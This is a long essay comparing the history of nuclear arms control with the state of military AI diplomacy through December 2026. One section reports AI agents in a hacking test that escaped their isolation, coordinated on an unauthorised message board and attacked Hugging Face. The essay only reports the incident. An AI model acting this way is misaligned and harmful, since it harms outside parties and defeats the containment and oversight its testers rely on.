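Kennedy warned about the spread of nuclear weapons to prevent it. If his warning helped produce the test ban and later the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that is part of the reason it did not come true. Snow and Wiesner also wanted to change what governments did. Wiesner wrote that another major war "will certainly occur" if countries continued to drift, and a year later he was advising the president.

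We can test this excuse against forecasts that came due before the remedies could have had much effect. Kennedy's 1960 forecast covered the years to 1964, when the test ban was barely a year old and there was no Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1958 intelligence forecast came due in the year that governments signed that treaty. Both forecasts were far too high, so the forecasters had overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb. The excuse is better for the 1963 warning, which extended to 1975, when the treaty had been in force for five years. Sweden, for example, had studied building a bomb and then given up the idea. But when the treaty came into force in 1970, there were already about four fewer nuclear states than Kennedy had feared, so the treaty probably does not explain the whole gap.

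Warnings can also make things worse. Someone who thinks war is inevitable has a reason to want it early, while the other side is weak. In the late 1940s Russell supported threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Mueller mentions Americans who wanted a preventive atomic war while only the United States had the bomb, and generals such as Omar Bradley who called the idea folly. He also blames exaggerated fears of China for the American war in Vietnam. That is a lot to attribute to one cause, but officials did cite those fears among their reasons.

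### Scoring pessimists about AI

Most of the forecasts that could not be scored lacked a date or depended on a condition that nobody could check. Predictions about AI often have the same faults, as in "There will never be meaningful arms control for AI". A better forecast would give a probability that the United States and China will not both have joined a binding treaty limiting autonomous weapons by 31 December 2035.

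The probability matters because a forecaster who said "certain" should be penalised more for being wrong than one who said "more likely than not". A common way to do this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If Snow's condition had been met, his certainty would have scored 1, the worst possible score. A forecaster who had given the same event a 30 per cent chance would have scored 0.09.

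We can learn little about anyone's judgement from a single score. If one person gives the 2035 treaty a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 40 per cent, and no treaty appears, the first gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.16, where lower is better. The second person may still have had the better estimate. To find out, we need many forecasts from each of them, so we have to ask about smaller events that will be settled sooner.

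Someone who predicts a disaster unless governments agree should say how likely it is both with and without an agreement. Snow and Kahn gave only one of these two estimates. If a forecaster puts the risk at 20 per cent without a treaty and 18 per cent with one, the treaty would reduce the risk only slightly, however alarming the warning sounds.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the nuclear case is in some respects a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend learning from how people reasoned at the time instead of relying mainly on what happened. The Pentagon list was based on good information about which countries could build a bomb but little about which would choose to. A forecaster who counts the states able to build autonomous weapons could also overestimate how many will, though probably by less, because these weapons are much cheaper than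 nuclear bombs and armies have more uses for them.

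## Why nuclear agreements came when they did

Anyone who counts 17 or 26 years forward from the start of AI diplomacy assumes that the passage of time helped produce the nuclear agreements. To some extent it did, because over two decades leaders die, negotiators learn and the weaker side catches up. But if the agreements depended on particular conditions, such as public fear or reconnaissance satellites, the number of years matters much less than when similar conditions might exist for AI.

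Historians and political scientists have proposed at least seven causes. They appeared at very different distances from the two agreements.

| Proposed cause | Date | Years before the test ban | Years before SALT I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stalin's death | March 1953 | 10.4 | 19.2 |
| Fallout from the Bravo test | March 1954 | 9.4 | 18.2 |
| First photographs from American spy satellites | August 1960 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
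| Arms control theory in print | 1960–61 | 2 to 3 | 11 to 12 |
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Soviet parity in missiles within sight | May 1968 | Came later | 4.0 |
| US Senate splits over missile defence | August 1969 | Came later | 2.8 |

A condition that had existed for nine years may have been necessary for an agreement, but it cannot explain why governments signed in a particular summer.

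### Stalin's death and the fear of fallout

Stalin wanted his own bomb, so his death removed an obstacle. Soviet policy loosened within about eighteen months of it. According to ICAAD's online chronology, Moscow first rejected a British and French plan for disarmament in stages, then changed its position on 30 September 1954. The London offer followed in May 1955. The United States, however, was no readier to agree than before. In June 1954 Eisenhower had accepted his officials' advice against a pause in testing, and the next year his government backed away from its earlier proposals. Stalin's death may have been necessary for both agreements, but it did not determine when either was reached.

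Fallout is a more plausible cause of the test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. In 1954, fallout from Bravo, a 15-megaton American test in the Pacific, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of them died, and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, have no doubt that radiation contributed to the death. Eisenhower worried about his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council two months after Bravo.

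This pressure helps explain the moratorium of 1958. That March the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests, which made the United States look like the obstacle to ending testing. In August, the day after the Conference of Experts finished its report, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year. Fear of fallout also explains why governments restricted tests before missiles, and why the 1963 treaty covered the tests that spread the most fallout.

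Fallout does not explain the five years between the moratorium and the treaty. Many officials never shared the public's alarm about it. At a National Security Council meeting in April 1962, only Kennedy seemed to take radiation in milk seriously, according to the U.S. Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Fallout also does not explain SALT I, since missiles in silos don't produce any.

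### Twenty inspections or three

By the spring of 1960, negotiators had agreed on most of a treaty. It would have banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as larger underground tests, with a moratorium on smaller ones. The heads of government were to meet in Paris that May to settle the two remaining questions, how long the moratorium would last and how many suspicious sites inspectors could visit each year. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

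The summit might have failed anyway, because the two sides were far apart on inspections. The figures below come from a chronology in Time, from Burr and Montford, and from the Office of the Historian.

| Date | Visits a year the United States wanted | Visits a year the Soviet Union would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | About 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
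| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No new figure | None |

The Americans arrived at 20 inspections by proposing to visit the sites of a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. Burr and Montford note that the new earthquake data, which had made the Americans more cautious, turned out to be wrong.

A misunderstanding made matters worse. In late 1962 the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspection visits, though Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the lower number, which Kennedy had never offered. The letter ended what the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* calls absolute Soviet opposition to inspections. Kennedy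 was privately willing to accept six or even five, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

The two governments had just come close to nuclear war, yet they were still apart by only two or three inspection visits a year. In his memoirs Khrushchev wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A secret 1963 paper for the US arms control agency similarly concluded that Moscow mainly feared visits would reveal targets.

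Leaving out underground tests avoided the inspection problem because, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, nobody then had to enter Soviet territory. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague opened talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would allow no inspections. The two envoys turned to a draft their governments had written in August 1962. Two days later the Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions, and in return the Soviet Union accepted a right to withdraw. The three delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July.

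After signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three on-site inspections a year and maintained that each country's own seismographs were enough, according to a history of the US arms control agency held by the LBJ Library (2025).

The United States had already proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so a lack of technology or of a treaty formula cannot explain the last four years of delay before the 1963 agreement. The treaty still required Moscow to decide that it wanted one.

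### Why Khrushchev accepted in 1963

The Cuban missile crisis, the usual explanation for the timing, made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to negotiate without making them agree on what to sign. In the letters that ended the crisis, both called for new efforts on arms control, and the December offer of inspections came within two months. But Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963.

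The Cuban missile crisis was the third serious crisis in thirty months and the only one that helped the arms control talks. The first two hurt them. The U-2 incident led to the collapse of the Paris summit in 1960, and the Soviet Union broke the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961 during a confrontation over Berlin.

Relations with China probably had more to do with the final change. The Soviet Union and China were quarrelling openly by summer 1963, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy around the time of Harriman's visit. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate. Kennedy also wanted to restrain China, and had told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet Union might join in action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest and predicted that a nuclear China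 would be "more restrained".

*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) puts Germany at the centre of its explanation for the test ban. Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and use them to challenge the division of the country, and they put pressure on West Berlin partly to warn against this. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev concluded that confrontation had failed. The test ban offered another way to keep West Germany from building a bomb, since any country that joined would find it much harder to develop one. In return, Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. This bargain is not in the treaty, so the evidence for it comes mostly from what officials said to one another.

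Concerns about China and Germany fit the timing better than concerns about fallout do, and they help explain why Khrushchev valued a treaty that let both superpowers keep developing warheads through underground tests.

### What inspectors see besides the weapons

The argument over three or seven visits was an example of the inspection dilemma that had helped sink the Baruch Plan. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) points out that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why states fail to agree, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. States usually refuse this because the inspectors would also learn other things.

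In the model, one state could arm in secret, and the other watches it and may respond with war or its own arms build-up. If no level of monitoring would catch cheating without also giving the watching state a large military advantage, the two reach no agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

When the watching state relies only on its own spies and sensors, an agreement can hold if

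δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret attempt costs k, succeeds with probability λ, and brings a gain of G if it works. The left-hand side is the loss if the agreement ends. S is what the two states together save by avoiding war or an arms race, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. δ slightly discounts outcomes in the next period.

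Suppose a year of secret work costs 1 point, has a 10 per cent chance of success and would be worth 50 points if it succeeded. The temptation is 4 points (a tenth of 50, less the cost). If the agreement saves 10 points and we ignore the discount, it holds even with imperfect monitoring, as long as that monitoring catches at least a third of attempts.

Suppose that only inspectors could catch that many, and that what they learned would make a war worth 8 points more to their own government. The agreement would have to give that government 8 extra points to stop it from using the information. That leaves 2 points to reward the other state for complying. Because this is less than the temptation of 4, the agreement fails even if the inspectors catch every attempt.

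Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so governments could check compliance with the naval treaties through spies and newspapers. They could not check armies and air forces that way, and Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The test ban, which needed no on-site inspections, also fits the pattern.

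A government that does not want an agreement can always complain about spying, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. Coe and Vaynman report in their online appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame. When talks fail over verification, the dispute may therefore be the cause, or it may hide a lack of interest in an agreement.

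### From the freeze proposal to Helsinki

On 21 January 1964 President Johnson sent a message to the disarmament conference in Geneva, where the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing numbers. In *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference*, Johnson (1964) hoped that future generations would remember 1964 as the year the world turned away from war. In July a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard (1964)).

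American officials had not worked out how to verify the freeze either. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Actions* records that in June they still disagreed about four questions, including how to control launchers and whether inspectors would need aircraft. They also worried about what Soviet inspectors might learn in American factories, and eventually decided that letting them inspect some of those plants was not in the American interest.

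SALT I resembled the freeze, except that the United States dropped its demand for inspections. The negotiators also counted launchers instead of missiles, because satellites could photograph a silo but not its contents. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. CIA director Richard Helms said in 1972 that photographic satellites were the main means of verifying SALT.

Satellites cannot be the whole explanation. Coe and Vaynman's appendix misdates SALT I to 1979 and places the arrival of American spy satellites between Johnson's 1964 freeze proposal and SALT I. The satellites had already been sending back film for more than three years when Johnson proposed the freeze. Their coverage and Washington's confidence in them improved afterwards. The appendix also mentions, only in a footnote, that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind.

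The timing of the Soviet reply supports this second explanation. The United States proposed talks in December 1966. According to *SALT Treaties*, the Soviet Union put off a clear answer until May 1968, when it could expect to match the number of American missiles. Washington could therefore do without inspectors because it had satellites, and Moscow would accept a ceiling because it was approaching parity. Parity does not explain the 1963 test ban, since the United States then had nearly seven times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union.

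Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, urged Kosygin to give up missile defences, and Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and aggression immoral. The American theory that defences could make war more likely had been in print for years. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, also accepted that a safer balance might need more of some weapons. Hedley Bull published a book on controlling the arms race the same year. The theory later shaped the ABM Treaty, but it had not yet persuaded Kosygin. It explains even less of the test ban, which did not protect either side's missiles from attack.

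In July 1968 Johnson announced that the American and Soviet governments would begin talks, which they planned to open at a summit in September. On 20 August the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson could not go ahead. The Soviet foreign ministry offered talks again on 20 January 1969, the day Nixon took office (Russian Life, 2007). Nixon first ordered a long review, and the delegations did not meet until 17 November, in Helsinki.

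The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and the change of American president delayed the SALT talks by about fourteen months. During that time American engineers kept testing missiles with multiple warheads, so a short delay for unrelated reasons made one of the most important limits harder to agree on.

### Missile defence and the search for advantage

Missile defence was the part of SALT that depended most on American domestic politics. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that Johnson, who was paying for the Vietnam War and large social programmes, did not want to pay for a race in missile defence as well. He also feared that conservatives would attack him if he limited American defences alone. A treaty that bound the Soviet Union would solve both problems.

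Nixon wanted to build a missile defence, and in March 1969 his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, proposed a system called Safeguard with a dozen sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 on paying for its first phase, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had thought American technology could win in missile defence. The vote convinced them that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, so they began to support a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to about the level Congress would fund. The State Department and the arms control agency already wanted tight limits because they thought defences were dangerous. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and Moscow accepted the principle at once.

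*The Purposes of Arms Control* also shows that Laird and Packard quickly changed their minds when Congress seemed more generous. By 1971 the Pentagon wanted four American sites for each Soviet one. The American delegation later reduced its demand to two for one, but Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equal numbers. The Pentagon did secure the right to keep testing permitted systems and researching new ones. It also secured the clause that later let the United States withdraw.

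Revisionist historians conclude from episodes like these that governments used arms control to gain or protect an advantage, as well as to make war less likely. McNamara told the Senate in 1963 that the test ban could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. Trachtenberg (2021), a critic of arms control, notes in *Overselling and Underperforming* that the Nixon administration presented SALT I as good for American security only if Congress also paid for new nuclear weapons. Cameron describes the agreements of 1963, 1968 and 1972 as joint efforts by the superpowers to manage Germany, the spread of the bomb and unrest at home and among their allies. Even Bull, a founder of arms control theory, wrote that the agreements helped to preserve "the existing distribution of power".

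Unlike the theory of stability, this account explains why both countries kept improving their weapons while they signed limits on them. It is less good at explaining when agreements came, since governments always want an advantage. The timing depended on when each government came to think that a limit would hurt it less than no limit, and the Pentagon reached that view in the autumn of 1969, after a tied vote.

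Broader financial pressure also mattered. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, argues in a 2021 paper for the think tank CSBA that Nixon pursued SALT largely because Vietnam was draining American resources. That explanation fits the early 1970s, but neither Vietnam nor missile defence was a reason for the test ban.

### Which causes could return for AI

Nuclear arms control was delayed mostly because conditions had to change first. Chance events affected the dates much less. If the Paris summit had succeeded, a test ban might have come three years earlier, and without the invasion of Czechoslovakia, SALT would have opened about fourteen months sooner. The passage of time mattered mainly because the Soviet Union was using it to build missiles, and would have mattered far less if the two arsenals had been equal from the start.

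Parity could recur without anyone planning it, if China catches up with the United States in military AI. It would be harder to recognise, because governments can count missile silos but have no agreed way to measure what software can do. When Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, multiple warheads were transforming missiles, but the two sides still limited launchers, in which they were roughly equal. The nuclear record therefore does not quite support the claim in ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* (2024) that it is absurd to expect the United States or China to hold back before AI reaches an obvious plateau.

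A shared fear of other countries could also lead to agreement again. Washington and Moscow agreed to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany before they agreed to limit their own. The United States and China might both want to keep the most dangerous military AI away from smaller states and armed groups, which would favour something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty over a limit on their own forces. Expense might also encourage agreement, particularly if a legislature refused to pay for a system that a rival was still free to build.

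Governments and researchers could prepare some of the other conditions. The draft of August 1962 let negotiators finish the test ban in less than two weeks once Khrushchev was willing. Work on monitoring the INF Treaty of 1987 began in late 1983, when the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory to study how to monitor missile factories from their gates. Talks had just broken down, but by the time the political mood changed, the laboratory had built a full-scale demonstration site. Similar preparation for AI agreements would be cheap compared with the weapons.

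Such work is less certain to produce anything as useful as the satellites, which the United States had built to spy on the Soviet Union, not to check a treaty. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Most of those computers serve civilian customers, a problem that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) call dual use in *Dual Use Deception*. SALT I limited launchers because satellites could see them. An AI agreement that relied on outside observation would probably limit buildings, chips or electricity for the same reason, rather than software.

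The other causes, Stalin's death, the shooting down of the U-2, the confrontation over Cuba and the tied Senate vote, were accidents, at least from the negotiators' point of view. A dangerous incident involving AI might set talks back, as the U-2 did, instead of helping them. The negotiators of 1963 also benefited from the fact that a nuclear explosion in the open air releases debris that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders. Negotiators writing rules about autonomous weapons would not have a similar physical advantage.

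## How far military AI diplomacy has got by December 2026

As of December 2026, no agreement limits the AI that the major military powers may build, test, deploy or use. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and the United States and China have talked about AI, with long gaps, since 2024. The talks have produced voluntary principles, a plan for a channel to report incidents, and two presidential understandings about keeping humans in charge. Only the American side has reported the second understanding.

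### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called on governments to stop developing robots that could kill on their own until they had agreed on rules. That November the members of the CCW decided to take up the subject, and their experts first met in May 2014. In December 2016 the members set up a formal group to continue the work. The UN cancelled the group's first session, planned for August 2017, because several members had not paid their dues.

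The group's first product was a list of eleven guiding principles, endorsed by its members in 2019, under which the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for using them. No government had to change anything it was doing. At a review conference in December 2021, many members wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the United States, Russia and India opposed this, and the conference agreed only to continue discussions. Three months later, just after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to the group's agenda, so the experts met informally.

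In November 2023 the members asked the experts to formulate the elements of an "instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair produced a draft with two parts. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war, such as those that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The second would require human judgement and control over all other autonomous weapons, through limits on what they may target and on where and for how long they may operate. The first part mostly repeats existing law, since using such weapons is already illegal. The second would restrict how armies use otherwise lawful weapons, so it would be a substantive agreement if it were binding and the major powers joined.

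The United States has long held that existing law is enough and has preferred voluntary good practices. Russia also sees no need for a new instrument. European governments have differed mainly over form. France and Germany proposed a political declaration in 2017, and in 2022 they and five other European countries supported the two-part approach. Austria, Belgium and Ireland want a treaty.

China says it favours a ban, but a paper it submitted in 2022 defined "unacceptable" weapons very narrowly. The definition covered only weapons that act without any human intervention, cannot be switched off once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed their makers' expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could accept a ban on it and go on building nearly everything it is now developing.

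The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, has been much more favourable than the CCW. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 its disarmament committee backed a similar resolution by 156 votes to 5, with the United States this time joining Russia in voting against. Assembly resolutions are not binding, but these votes show how far the CCW's consensus rule has held back what most governments say they want.

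### The review conference of November 2026

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. The CCW's next review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was the last realistic chance to start negotiating one anywhere near that deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed beforehand that members launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By the middle of that week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

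The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Diplomats then argued for hours overnight over a handful of words, finishing after four in the morning on 21 November. The experts have until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, and its legal force is undecided.

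The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge the result was disappointing "but could have been much worse". The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one, because elaborating an instrument is closer to drafting one than formulating its elements was. But the seven countries did not get the negotiations they had asked for, and any of the convention's 128 parties can still block the result in 2028. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for controls on AI, complained that governments had agreed to talk about the issue "for the 14th year".

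Some observers and former military officers want to move talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW, as states did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. But in 2017, 122 states adopted a UN treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and none of the nine countries that have them has joined. Around 100 governments could probably write a treaty on autonomous weapons within a few years if they stopped waiting for the United States and Russia. A forecaster would have to decide in advance whether a treaty without the main producers counts.

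### Voluntary principles

Two other efforts cover military AI more broadly and commit governments to less. One is a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China signed.

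The United States introduced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the United States removed before it invited other governments to join in November 2023.

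Both sets of principles may influence how allied armies buy and test equipment. Neither set provides for inspections or penalties, and support for the summit documents fell as they became more specific.

### Washington and Beijing, 2023 to September 2026

The American-Chinese talks began with a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. AI Safety in China #5 reported that the two countries announced a government dialogue on AI after the meeting. Their officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both countries' accounts of the meeting included the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise for their own weapons in 2022, so the new element was China's agreement.

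AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with producing the Lima statement. That may give the meeting too much credit, since the discussion drifted into trade and politics. The statement limits a use of AI in principle, which is more than a hotline does, but it doesn't define control or provide a way to check it. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to open a new dialogue.

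Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the new dialogue aimed to stop powerful AI models from spreading to "non-state actors". The Americans did not present it as arms control. Its aim is closer to that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty than that of SALT I, since it concerns what third parties might do with the technology. Some Chinese scholars wanted to go further on military questions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the Lima commitment to the other nuclear powers and working out its operational details, but he considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

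Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months for them to happen. He met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, and China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

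Two days later both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. They also established a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The American announcement described the subject of the dialogue as "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

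The same summit produced a more obviously military promise. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum would cover crises in general, not only those involving AI.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote at the time that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The choice of negotiators also suggests limited ambitions. The US Treasury and a Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy have led the talks on AI, as well as those on tariffs and coal. By contrast, when the United States negotiated the hotline and the test ban, it already had a government agency devoted to arms control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without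 agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the week of the Geneva conference. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His descriptions of the agreement, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), do not quite match. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he spoke only of launching a "major military operation".

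A rule requiring humans to take part in every military decision that involves AI would forbid many autonomous weapons. If the rule covered only the launch of a major operation, a general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets. This narrower rule would barely constrain China or the United States, since neither is likely to let a machine start a war anyway. It is also the only version compatible with the position American diplomats were defending in Geneva that week.

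The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had used nearly the same words beside Trump at the White House in September, when nobody presented them as a military agreement.

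| | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Bessent, in a television interview | Xinhua's official report of the meeting |
| Who is committed | Both presidents | Xi states what both countries should do |
| What humans control | Military decisions, or major military actions | AI in general |
| Mention of armed forces | Yes | None |

Neither government appears to have published a text. A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither had explained how the understanding would work. Official reports of such meetings are short, and Xi may have agreed to something in conversation that his officials preferred not to write down, so China's silence does not prove that Bessent invented the understanding. But the Chinese government included the nuclear commitment in its own account in 2024, so it can record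 this kind of promise when it wants to. Until it records this one, a forecaster should treat the Shenzhen understanding as an American report of a conversation.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The issues reported as unresolved after Shenzhen are tariffs and the trade truce. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the summit's themes, under innovation, but the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The first sign of progress on military AI to look for is whether the Chinese account of the Miami meeting contains the words Bessent used.

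### Whether the Hugging Face break-in led to the incident channel

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two months later, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. This looks like a small version of 1962 and 1963, when the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline, but the resemblance may be misleading.

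None of the reports on the channel makes that connection. Roytburg's article covers both the American proposal and the break-in, but mentions the break-in only when describing a speech to the UN Security Council by Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Delangue said the safeguards on closed American models had stopped his staff from using them for defence, so they had turned to an open Chinese model. He drew a lesson about open models and did not ask for a channel between governments.

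The idea of a channel also predates the break-in. On 12 May, Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents and warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. In September, Xiao (2026) argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that two years without official talks was remarkable, citing the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI. Incidents in general were therefore part of the discussion, and the public evidence supports saying only that the one at Hugging Face may have made officials more receptive.

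The hotline has a much clearer origin. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to transmit, translate and decode, so both governments experienced the delays directly. By contrast, the agents at Hugging Face attacked a private company, and no government mistook the attack for an act of war.

### Comparison with the nuclear agreements

The 1963 hotline is the pre-1972 nuclear agreement most like the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to. The channel does not restrict what either country builds or uses. Berkowitz notes that people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". For now it is less developed than the hotline was, because the 1963 agreement included a technical annex specifying the cable route and equipment, and the line was working ten weeks later.

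The duty to report AI accidents in the American proposal in New York would also resemble an agreement of September 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That agreement came eight years after the hotline. A promise to report accidents is harder to secure than a way to send messages, because it requires a government to admit embarrassing facts to a rival.

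| AI step | Kind of agreement | Closest nuclear step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Political principles | American-Soviet disarmament principles, 1961 |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Political statement on use | Reagan-Gorbachev statement that nuclear war must never be fought, 1985 |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Confidence-building measure, details unpublished | Hotline, 1963, or accidents agreement, 1971 |
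| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Unwritten, reported by one side | None |
| CCW mandate to 2028 | Agreement to keep talking | UN disarmament subcommittee, 1954 to 1957 |

The Shenzhen understanding is unsigned, as the test moratorium of 1958 was, but the governments of 1958 announced their pauses publicly, and each could detect most of the other's explosions. No foreign observer can tell whether an officer reviewed a target list before approving it.

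The hotline does not show that a limit will soon follow. The test ban came so soon after it only because negotiators already had a draft, whereas Washington and Beijing are not negotiating any limit on military AI. The telephone link their defence ministries have had since 2008 has also proved unreliable. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese minister declined to take the American call.

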